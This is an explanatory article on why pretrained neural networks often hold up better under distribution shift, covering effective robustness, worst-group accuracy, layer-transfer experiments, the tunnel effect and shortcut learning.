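# Why Transfer Learning Can Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness: Pretrained Features, Shortcuts and Under-Fitted Neurons

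## What transfer learning and out-of-distribution robustness mean

Transfer learning means reusing a neural network trained on one dataset as the starting point for a different task. For example, an engineer who wants to detect tumours in tissue slides can take a network trained to sort everyday photographs and continue training it on the slides. This saves data and computing time. The adapted network also often makes fewer mistakes when the inputs change, such as when slides come from a hospital that stains its tissue differently. Researchers call this out-of-distribution robustness, and they have proposed several explanations for why transfer learning can improve it.

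### Networks, features and pretrained weights

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The formula consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the weights and b an adjustable offset. Pixel values or words encoded as numbers enter at the bottom layer, and a score for each possible answer comes out at the top.

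Training sets the network's weights by gradient descent, which lowers a loss function in many small steps. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Each step computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient, ∇L) and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size. A weight doesn't change when its gradient is zero, so the finished network can still reflect its initialization, the values from which training starts.

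A feature is a property of the input, such as an edge, a texture or the sense of a word, that the network computes and can use for its prediction. The final layer, or head, turns features into predictions.

Training "from scratch" means starting from random weights. With pretraining, developers first train the network on a large general dataset, then give it a new head and adapt it to the new task. In vision, the general dataset has often been ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Fine-tuning continues to train all the weights on the new task's data, while linear probing keeps the pretrained layers fixed and trains only the head. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) note in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that fine-tuning typically gives higher accuracy than linear probing on familiar data.

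### Three ways in which inputs change

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the task's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. OOD data can differ from the training data in several ways, and a network that performs well under one kind of difference may fail under another.

A natural shift is a change in the data that nobody designed to fool the model. In iWildCam, a widely used test, the model identifies the species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The test photographs come from different cameras than the training photographs, and angle, lighting and background vary from camera to camera.

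Biased training data cause a different kind of failure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a cat and dog classifier whose training photographs show 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. The setting then predicts the animal fairly well, and a network can use it as a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data and on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. If the correlation reverses, accuracy falls, even though the training data included some outdoor cats. This is called an "in-support" shift, whereas a move from daytime to night-time photographs is not. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that gradient descent can produce such failures even in linear classifiers on problems that look easy to learn.

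Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has slightly altered. Researchers limit the alteration so that the picture still looks the same to a person. A common limit for small images is 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019), alterations within that limit reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 96.0% to 0.0%.

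Robustness to one kind of change carries over poorly to other kinds. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Fine-tuning also seems to affect adversarial and OOD robustness differently. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) attributes adversarial weakness to fragile low-level features, and OOD accuracy to transferable features that fine-tuning damages less.

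### Accuracy on the line, and robustness above it

A model's accuracy on OOD data reflects both its robustness and its general competence. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

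The confusion also arises with real models. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances, larger models had higher OOD accuracy because they were better classifiers in general. Holding ID accuracy constant made the correlation between model size and OOD accuracy negative in one model family, at −0.358.

To compare models fairly, we need to know what OOD accuracy to expect from a given ID accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern deep networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a later re-creation of its test set, the line explained 99.5% of the variance across 1,060 models. For satellite photographs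 from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of ID data moved a model only along the line.

The line is straightest when both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 97.7% becomes roughly 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. Some researchers use the very similar logit scale, ln(p/(1−p)).

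Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced, is a model's height above this line:

ρ = (actual OOD accuracy) − β(ID accuracy), with β(x) = Φ(a·Φ⁻¹(x) + b).

The slope a and intercept b come from fitting the line to models trained without any technique specifically meant to improve robustness. In the study of pretraining, these are models trained from scratch.

As an invented example, suppose the fit gives a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, and a pretrained model has 90% ID accuracy and 82% OOD accuracy. On the probit scale 90% is 1.28, so the line predicts 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 ≈ 0.73, which converts back to 76.6%. The model's effective robustness is therefore 82 − 76.6 = 5.4 points. A model trained from scratch with 95% ID accuracy and 84.5% OOD accuracy has higher OOD accuracy than the pretrained model but zero effective robustness, because the line predicts 84.5% for it. Comparing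 the drops from ID to OOD accuracy would not measure effective robustness either, because along this line the drop shrinks from 13.4 points at 90% ID accuracy to 10.5 points at 95% while effective robustness stays at zero.

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model can lie well above the line and still have low out-of-distribution accuracy, so both the height above the line and the accuracy itself matter.

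Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred on +μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ decides by the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy on the probit scale is θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). The shift then moves the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one (β is here just a number), and changes the spread to γσ. Substituting these values gives

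new probit accuracy = (α/γ) × old probit accuracy + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖.

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, leaving a straight line with slope α/γ. The argument requires θ to be independent of Δ, and pretraining can break that condition. If the pretraining data contain information about the direction of the shift, the last term can be positive and the model can rise above the line. In practice, networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the line for the CIFAR-10 re-creations and the satellite images, but followed a different trend on the wildlife photographs.

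### Where the line misleads

Under some shifts, a line fitted to ID and OOD accuracy predicts OOD accuracy poorly. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make the slope negative, so that models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy.

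A good overall fit can also hide such a reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched OOD test sets for subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. On chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset with about three quarters of the images. Because a search for such subsets will tend to find some, the team checked its selections on models not used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive trend.

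Pretrained models raise a further difficulty because they have learned from two datasets, and it is not obvious which should count as "in-distribution". *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the web. The web-trained models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ID test used web photographs. The paper therefore proposes predicting OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies. In one comparison, this reduced the effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models on a CIFAR-10 re-creation from 3.91 points to 0.56. Part of the robustness that earlier studies credited to broad training data may therefore come from the choice of ID test.

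### Worst-group accuracy

For biased data, researchers usually prefer a more direct measure, the accuracy on the group of test examples where the model does worst. Each group is one combination of label and spurious attribute. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a now standard test made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.

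A network fine-tuned in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the spurious attribute is gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly, so they had fitted the rare cases without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

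Worst-group accuracy depends on identifying the right groups and on their composition staying the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of the Waterbirds dataset, and the worst-group accuracy of one leading method dropped by about 34.7%.

### The puzzle

Higher in-distribution accuracy does not fully explain why pretrained networks do better on OOD data, because a network trained from scratch can match that accuracy if it trains for long enough. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to find and outline objects in COCO, a set of images of everyday scenes, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. After 180,000 training steps, a mid-sized network scored 40.3 with pretraining and 36.8 without it in average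 precision, the usual measure for this task, which is out of 100. After 540,000 steps, the network trained from scratch scored 41.3 and the pretrained one 41.1. On this evidence, pretraining gave the network a head start by supplying edge and texture features that a randomly initialized network can also learn with enough training.

The result held with far less data, up to a point:

| COCO training images | From scratch | Pretrained |
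|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

The network trained from scratch fitted its training data but did poorly on new images when the training set was smaller than some threshold between 3,500 and 10,000 images. Above that threshold, pretraining gave no lasting advantage on familiar data, so any benefit on unfamiliar data needs a separate explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues replied within months that the benefit of pretraining was in robustness.

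*Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation* (Mathis, Biasi and colleagues, 2019) compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on both familiar and unseen horses. The networks were trained to locate 22 body parts in video frames of ten racehorses, with twenty other horses held back for testing. With about 1,470 training frames and six times as many training steps, the networks trained from scratch closely matched the pretrained ones on new frames of the ten familiar horses. On the unseen horses, they stopped improving early and remained less accurate than the pretrained networks, even though the team had tuned their training schedules for that test. The pretrained networks' advantage on the unseen horses was more than twofold. It appeared in the larger networks but not in the smallest family, MobileNetV2, so pretraining alone does not guarantee it.

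Researchers have proposed three reasons why a pretrained model can handle unfamiliar data better than one trained from scratch, even when both are equally accurate on familiar data. The first is that pretrained layers carry general features, learned from far more varied data than the new task offers, which remain useful when conditions change. The second is that pretraining makes the model less likely to rely on shortcuts, because features that stay predictive are already available when training on the new task begins. The third is that a small dataset may leave some neurons under-fitted, with incoming weights still close to their random starting values. Pretraining may have already given those weights sensible values before an unfamiliar input activates the neurons.

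## The feature hierarchy and why pretrained layers can be reused

The usual explanation of why transfer learning works is that an image network builds its features in stages. Layers near the input detect simple patterns, such as edges and patches of colour. Middle layers combine these into corners, textures and parts of objects, and the last layers detect things specific to the training task, such as the face of one breed of dog. Almost any image task needs edges and textures, so a new network can reuse the early layers even when its task is unrelated to the original one.

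Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on photographs nearly always develop the same two kinds of first-layer feature: colour blobs, and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges of a particular width and direction. These features appear with or without labels in the training, and so reliably that their absence suggests a software bug. The last layer must be specific to its task because it has one output per class. The features change from general to specific somewhere between these two layers, and the team measured where.

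### Copying layers from one network to another

Yosinski and colleagues randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. For each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, added new layers with random weights on top, and trained only those on B. If the resulting network was as accurate as one trained entirely on B, the first n layers of network A were general enough for B.

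Splitting a network in two may itself lower its accuracy, so the experiment had a control. The team copied the first n layers of network B, froze them and retrained the upper layers on the same task. Since the copied features were learned on that task, any loss of accuracy must come from the split.

A network trained entirely on B classified 62.5% of test images correctly. Copying the first two layers of network A caused almost no loss of accuracy, copying the third as well caused a slight loss, and copying four to seven layers caused a larger one. The control also lost accuracy when the network was split near the middle, especially after layers 4 and 5, because neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training and training new upper layers could not restore that adaptation. This effect explained most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while features too specific to A explained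 most of it at layers 6 and 7.

Copying layers reduced accuracy more when the tasks were less similar. Copying seven layers reduced accuracy by 25% when A contained 551 classes of man-made things and B contained 449 classes of natural things, compared with 8% for the random halves. Even these features worked better than random features, which brought accuracy close to chance once they filled three or more layers.

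Fine-tuning the copied layers made the networks 1.6% more accurate on average than networks trained only on B, even though B was a large dataset. Fine-tuned versions of the control trained for just as long without a similar improvement, so longer training did not explain the gain. All these tests used images from the same source as the training images, so they showed that features can be useful for other classes but did not measure robustness to changed conditions.

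### Shuffling the image

If pretraining helps because features are reused, it should help less when the new images lack the patterns those features detect. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) tested this on photographs, clip art, quick hand drawings and chest X-rays by comparing networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch. Pretraining helped most with the photographs, but it also helped with the drawings and X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet's images.

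The team then cut the 224-by-224-pixel images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Blocks of 8 by 8 pixels destroy the outlines of objects but keep short pieces of edge. Blocks of a single pixel leave only the collection of colours that the image contained. For each block size, the team computed the relative benefit of pretraining,

(A_pre − A_scratch) / A_pre,

where A_pre and A_scratch are the test accuracies with and without pretraining. If these were 60% and 45%, for example, the relative benefit would be 25%.

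On photographs and clip art, the benefit of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as the feature hierarchy predicts, but on drawings it did not. The benefit for drawings also stopped growing after about ten passes through the pretraining data, while for photographs and clip art it kept growing until about the sixtieth. A network apparently learns early in pretraining whatever helps with drawings.

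Training speed depended even less on recognizable patterns. Pretrained networks learned about equally fast at every block size, while networks trained from scratch slowed drastically as the blocks shrank. Edge detectors are useless on an image of shuffled pixels, so the speed must come from something else. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute it to low-level statistics of the data, meaning the distribution of pixel values.

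### From general features to robust predictions

The hierarchy suggests an argument for why pretrained networks should also be more robust:

1. Early features are general.
2. General features keep their meaning when conditions change. An edge is an edge by day and by night.
3. Fine-tuning preserves these features.
4. A fine-tuned network is therefore more robust than one trained from scratch.

The layer-copying experiment supports the claim that early features are general, at least for the first two layers of an eight-layer image network. Consistent with this, Neyshabur and colleagues found that later layers tolerated less noise added to their weights than earlier layers did, and interpreted this as a sign of specialization.

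Neither experiment used shifted test data, so neither tested whether general features keep their meaning under a shift. The claim is also ambiguous, because a feature can still detect the same thing while its output changes. For example, a detector for pink patches is useful for many tasks, and it still detects pink when a hospital changes the stain on its tissue slides. But its output changes with the stain, and the head, which was trained on the old slides, may now give the wrong answer. Robustness requires features whose outputs stay stable when irrelevant conditions change, and usefulness across many tasks doesn't guarantee that.

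There is good evidence that fine-tuning preserves features in the early layers. Neyshabur and colleagues compared networks using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two layers represent a set of images in the same way. The similarity between a pretrained network and the same network after fine-tuning on X-rays fell steadily from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last block of layers. Two networks fine-tuned separately from the same weights had a similarity of 0.82 in the first block, compared with 0.001 for a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch. On photographs, a network with weights halfway between those of two fine-tuned networks performed as well as either of them, but accuracy was far lower halfway between two networks trained from scratch.

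The later layers change much more. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern of early layers being reused and later ones adapting, and found that with more data, earlier layers adapt too. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) examined what individual neurons respond to before and after an ImageNet network was trained to classify faces. The high-level face features were mostly absent beforehand, so the network learned them from the new data. Fine-tuning can also distort features that were already good.

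Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if a network trained from scratch also learned worse features. This is doubtful for edges and colours, because the COCO experiments of He and colleagues suggest that a network can also learn them from scratch. Pretraining on ImageNet also gave no effective robustness on satellite photographs, although edges are as useful there as in other images.

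### Pretraining with few natural images, or none

In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) tested how much data the early layers need. They pretrained AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, on a single photograph, which they cropped, rescaled, rotated and recoloured to make more than a million training images. The training needed no labels. In one version, they rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network learned to predict the rotation. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on each layer's output to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

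| Pretraining | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| One photograph, predicting rotation | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
| 1.28 million photographs, predicting rotation | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| 1.28 million photographs with labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

First-layer features learned from one photograph were as good as those learned from the whole labelled dataset, but fifth-layer features were 28.6 points worse. The alterations made to the photograph mattered more than the photograph itself. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, Asano and colleagues found that first-layer features learned from a single unaltered image performed about as well as random ones (57.9% against 57.8%). Applying the full set of alterations raised this to 68.1%, above the 66.5% from ordinary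 supervised training.

Good early features need very little data, which further weakens the simplest version of the robustness argument. A lasting difference in robustness would then have to come mainly from deeper layers, or from properties of the pretrained weights that have little to do with particular features.

*Pre-training without Natural Images* (Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the photographs used in pretraining with fractals, intricate patterns that a computer draws by repeatedly applying a few simple geometric transformations. Each set of transformations defines one category, and the network learns to tell the categories apart. On some tasks, pretraining on these images gave higher accuracy than pretraining on ImageNet. The number of fractal images seems to matter little, since *Scaling Backwards* (2024) reports that 1,000 worked at least as well as the original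 million.

The training data need not even be images. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) first trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches, on sequences of abstract symbols generated by simple algorithms. Spending 1% of the training budget on these sequences let a network match full ImageNet pretraining with 28% fewer photographs. *Procedural Core* (2026), which builds on this method, explains that the part of the network that reads in the symbols stays frozen at random values and is later discarded. The benefit must therefore come from the layers that combine information across a sequence, and cannot consist of edge or object detectors.

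These results concern accuracy, but Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured effective robustness directly in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pretrained networks on various datasets, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 iWildCam photographs and tested them on photographs from unfamiliar cameras. Pretraining on fractals made the networks more robust than training from scratch did, but natural-looking images helped far more, even when there were ten times as many fractals. Pretraining on 150,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion worked as well as using the same number of photographs, although generated images did slightly worse at a million.

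The subject of the pretraining images made little difference. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's inanimate objects had about the same effective robustness as networks pretrained only on its animals, even though the task was to identify animals. The amount of data mattered more. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave roughly the robustness of training from scratch, while 25,000 were enough for a clear improvement. So some of the benefit requires no knowledge of the natural world, and a larger part requires natural-looking images, which don't have to show the kinds of objects the network will later identify.

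### Late layers that discard information

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *The Tunnel Effect* that a network's deeper layers can discard information that another task would need. They trained several kinds of network on small images, then trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the classifier at layer 7 already reached 95% of the final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining ones the tunnel.

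The tunnel compresses the extractor's output. Masarczyk and colleagues measured each layer's numerical rank, the number of directions in which its outputs vary appreciably from image to image. Inside the tunnel, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Ten directions are enough to tell ten classes apart, but images that differ only in other ways end up with nearly the same outputs. When the team trained new classifiers on each layer's outputs to recognize ten classes from a different dataset, accuracy fell along with the rank, and the best layer was usually the last one before the tunnel.

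On this evidence, a deep pretrained network should be a poor starting point for unfamiliar data unless its last layers are removed. But the experiments used only images of 32 by 32 pixels and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, repeated them under more varied conditions, with 64 networks and 8,604 linear classifiers. Their main measure is

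r = 100 × a_p / a_m,

where a_m is the accuracy on a new dataset at the best layer and a_p the accuracy at the last layer before the head. If the best layer gives 80% and the last one 60%, r is 75% and the tunnel has cost a quarter of the accuracy. When r is 100%, there is no tunnel.

The tunnel was strong in 39 of the 64 networks (r below 80%), medium in 13, weak in 8 and negligible in 4. Several choices in training and design made a large difference:

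| Comparison | Average r |
|---|---|
| Training without or with randomly cropped and mirrored images | 64.3% or 78.4% |
| 17 or 11 layers in the same family of networks | 69.4% or 89.2% |
| Shrinking small images in the first stages of the network, or not | 64.9% or 84.4% |

The number of training classes had the greatest effect on r. When Harun and colleagues divided a fixed set of 10,000 training images among 10, 50 or 100 classes, the tunnel was much weaker with more classes. Adding images per class made relatively little difference, but higher image resolution also weakened the tunnel. Among eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset, most had no tunnel, and only the two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. The team therefore revised the hypothesis to say that the extractor gets longer as the training data becomes more diverse, and takes up the whole network when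 the data is diverse enough.

This suggests a more plausible version of the hierarchy argument. A network trained from scratch on a small task with few classes needs few distinctions, so it may compress its late features, whereas pretraining on a thousand classes forces a network to keep many distinctions that may be useful later. However, in the tunnel experiments, the researchers tested "out-of-distribution" performance by training a new classifier on a new dataset with new classes, which is easier than applying an existing classifier to changed inputs. They also kept the networks frozen, and fine-tuning on a small task might compress the late layers again.

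The gaps may explain an apparent conflict with the iWildCam results. Ramanujan and colleagues also varied the number of classes while keeping the total number of pretraining images constant, and found no effect on robustness. But they fine-tuned every layer, which could rebuild late layers that pretraining had compressed.

### Classifiers trained on intermediate layers

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, tested the layers under shifts where the classes stay the same. They took networks already trained on a task, froze them and attached a linear classifier to an earlier layer, ignoring everything above it:

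prediction scores = W_l r_l(x) + b_l.

Here r_l(x) is the output of layer l for image x, and W_l and b_l are the new classifier's weights and offsets. In the stricter version of the test, the classifier learned only from the original, biased training data. The figures are worst-group accuracies, and the third dataset is a variant of CelebA with several spurious attributes.

| Dataset | Classifier on the last layer before the head | Classifier on the best earlier layer |
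|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Such gaps could arise because the last layer lacks the necessary information, or because a classifier trained on biased data weights that information badly. The second explanation fits Waterbirds better, since classifiers trained on data from the shifted distribution did about equally well on the last layer (93.9%) and the one before it (94.0%). On MultiCelebA, an earlier layer still did 6.3 points better than the last layer when classifiers were trained on data from the shifted distribution, so the last layer had probably lost some information.

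Uselis and Oh also provide a rare direct test of whether features stay stable under a shift. For each group of images, such as blond men, they compared the average squared distance between training and test images, as a layer represents them, with the average among the training images themselves:

sensitivity = |1 − D(train, test) / D(train, train)|.

A sensitivity of zero means that the test images are no further from the training images than the training images are from each other. For minority groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, intermediate layers had much lower sensitivity than the last layer. This supports the premise that more general features are more stable, but it compares layers within one network, so it does not show whether pretraining makes features more stable.

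The gains were smaller for other shifts. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar disturbances, the best earlier layer was 2 to 5 points more accurate on average. On two collections of unusual ImageNet pictures, the gain was less than one point. Choosing the best layer also required a validation set, which for several datasets came from the shifted distribution, so using the method requires some knowledge of the new conditions.

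More recently, *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) examined a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. The less the new images resembled the pretraining data, the worse the model's last layers performed compared with its middle ones. After fine-tuning on the new images, the last layer was the best again.

A later and larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, November 2026), covered 15 vision models and 18 datasets. In one test, the researchers trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied them to corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the best location in the network gained a larger advantage over the final output and moved closer to the input. Models pretrained on more data benefited less from choosing the best location, which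 removed 15.7% of the errors for the models with the least pretraining data and 7.6% for those with the most. The model families also differ in design and training method, so the amount of data may not be the only cause. Still, the trend agrees with the finding that diverse pretraining leaves late layers less specialized.

Late layers are still useful, but they miss some images that earlier layers classify correctly. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) reports that, for one widely used pretrained model, 18% to 76% of the images that the last layer's classifier got wrong, depending on the dataset, were classified correctly from at least one earlier layer. This is an upper limit on what earlier layers could add, since in practice nobody knows in advance which layer to trust for a given image. With eleven earlier layers, some will also be right by luck.

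### When the hierarchy lacks the needed features

Sometimes no layer has the features a task requires. In RxRx1, the task is to identify from microscope images which genetic treatment human cells received. The images come from separate laboratory runs, and the cells look slightly different from run to run. Odonnat and colleagues tested four large pretrained vision models. With a linear classifier on the final layer, the models reached 95% to 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 2% to 5% on RxRx1. Using features from the best location in each network roughly doubled the RxRx1 accuracy, to about 10% at most.

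The task is hard because there are over a thousand possible treatments, but the feature hierarchy may also help explain the low scores. Training on photographs rewards a network for treating two pictures of the same kind of thing as alike. Every picture in RxRx1 shows cells, and the network has to identify the treatment from small differences in their shape, texture and arrangement. The early layers still detect the outlines of cells, but the later layers weren't trained to combine those outlines into the distinctions this task requires.

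An engineer would therefore have to retrain the later layers on cell images. These layers would learn their features from the laboratory runs in the training set, much as the face features in *Visualizing Transfer Learning* came from the face dataset. The new features could depend on the peculiarities of those runs just as easily as features trained from scratch, so pretraining would offer little protection when images arrive from a new run.

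## Shortcut learning and why networks prefer easy cues

A network that learns new features from a small dataset can pick up anything in it that predicts the label, including cues that have little to do with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could predict it reasonably well while learning little about the disease.

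Text models also learn shortcuts. BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, scored above chance on a test of argument comprehension partly by detecting the word "not". Its accuracy dropped to chance when researchers removed such cues from the data.

### Which decision rules count as shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by sorting decision rules into four classes, each contained in the one before. Their example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

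1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Answer 'star' if the picture contains a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because moons are white too.
2. Rules that work on the training data. Some of these, such as memorizing each picture, fail on new pictures from the same source.
3. Rules that also work on new data from the same source. Here a network could use the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
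4. The intended rule, which also works when conditions change. Here that is the rule based on shape.

A shortcut is a rule in class 3 that is not in class 4. The network in the example learned a rule based on position, so its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

Overfitting belongs to class 2 because an overfitted rule, unlike a shortcut, fails on an ordinary test set. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, trained a large network on handwritten digits whose colours were correlated with the digit. Its accuracy was 99.9% on new coloured digits and 38.4% on ordinary ones. Testing on more coloured digits would not have revealed this drop. Overfitting and shortcut learning can also occur together, as in the Waterbirds networks that memorized the rare cases.

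Networks also fail on unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. A night photograph may hide an animal's outline, so even a network that had learned the intended rule couldn't classify it. When a shortcut causes the failure, the core feature is still present. A cow on a beach, for example, has the same shape as a cow on grass. Geirhos and colleagues therefore require a good OOD test to have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out testing an image classifier on random noise.

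Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people intend. Position would be a good rule for sorting stars from moons if the pictures always came from the same source, and the training data contains no evidence that they won't.

### What makes a shortcut possible

A network learns a shortcut when the data contains a cue that predicts the label without being part of the task, and that cue is easier for the network to learn than the intended one.

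Many such cues reflect real regularities, such as cows standing on grass, so collecting more data from the same kinds of places doesn't remove them. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many such cues.

Which cues a network learns easily depends on its design, its training data, the loss function and how gradient descent changes the weights. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, which would prevent it from using the position rule for stars and moons. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, measures only how much probability the network gives to the correct label. Once an easy cue has made that probability high, little training signal is left for learning harder cues, an effect known as gradient starvation.

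Dagaev and colleagues tested whether shortcuts are the easy part of a dataset. They added a small coloured line, or a faint pattern of noise, to 30% of the images in pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They then trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, too small to learn much about objects, and recorded how confidently it classified each training image. Its confidence predicted whether an image contained the coloured line with 91.5% accuracy. A large network's confidence was 70.0% accurate, the same as always predicting "no line". The large network could classify all the images, so its confidence did not distinguish the easy ones.

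### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules over complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured its strength by building datasets in which several features predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity.

In two of the datasets, each feature is a single number. For a linear feature, one cut-off separates the two classes. For a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so a classifier needs several cut-offs. A "7-slab" feature requires more. One dataset combines a linear feature with several 5-slab features, and the other combines a 5-slab feature with several 7-slab features.

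After training, the team scrambled some of the features so that they no longer carried information about the label. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the others left it at 1.0, so the networks had used only the simplest feature. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding more complex features did not change it.

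Networks ignored the 5-slab feature in one dataset and used only that feature in the other. A network's preference for a feature therefore depends on which other features are available, so we can't call a feature a likely shortcut without looking at the alternatives.

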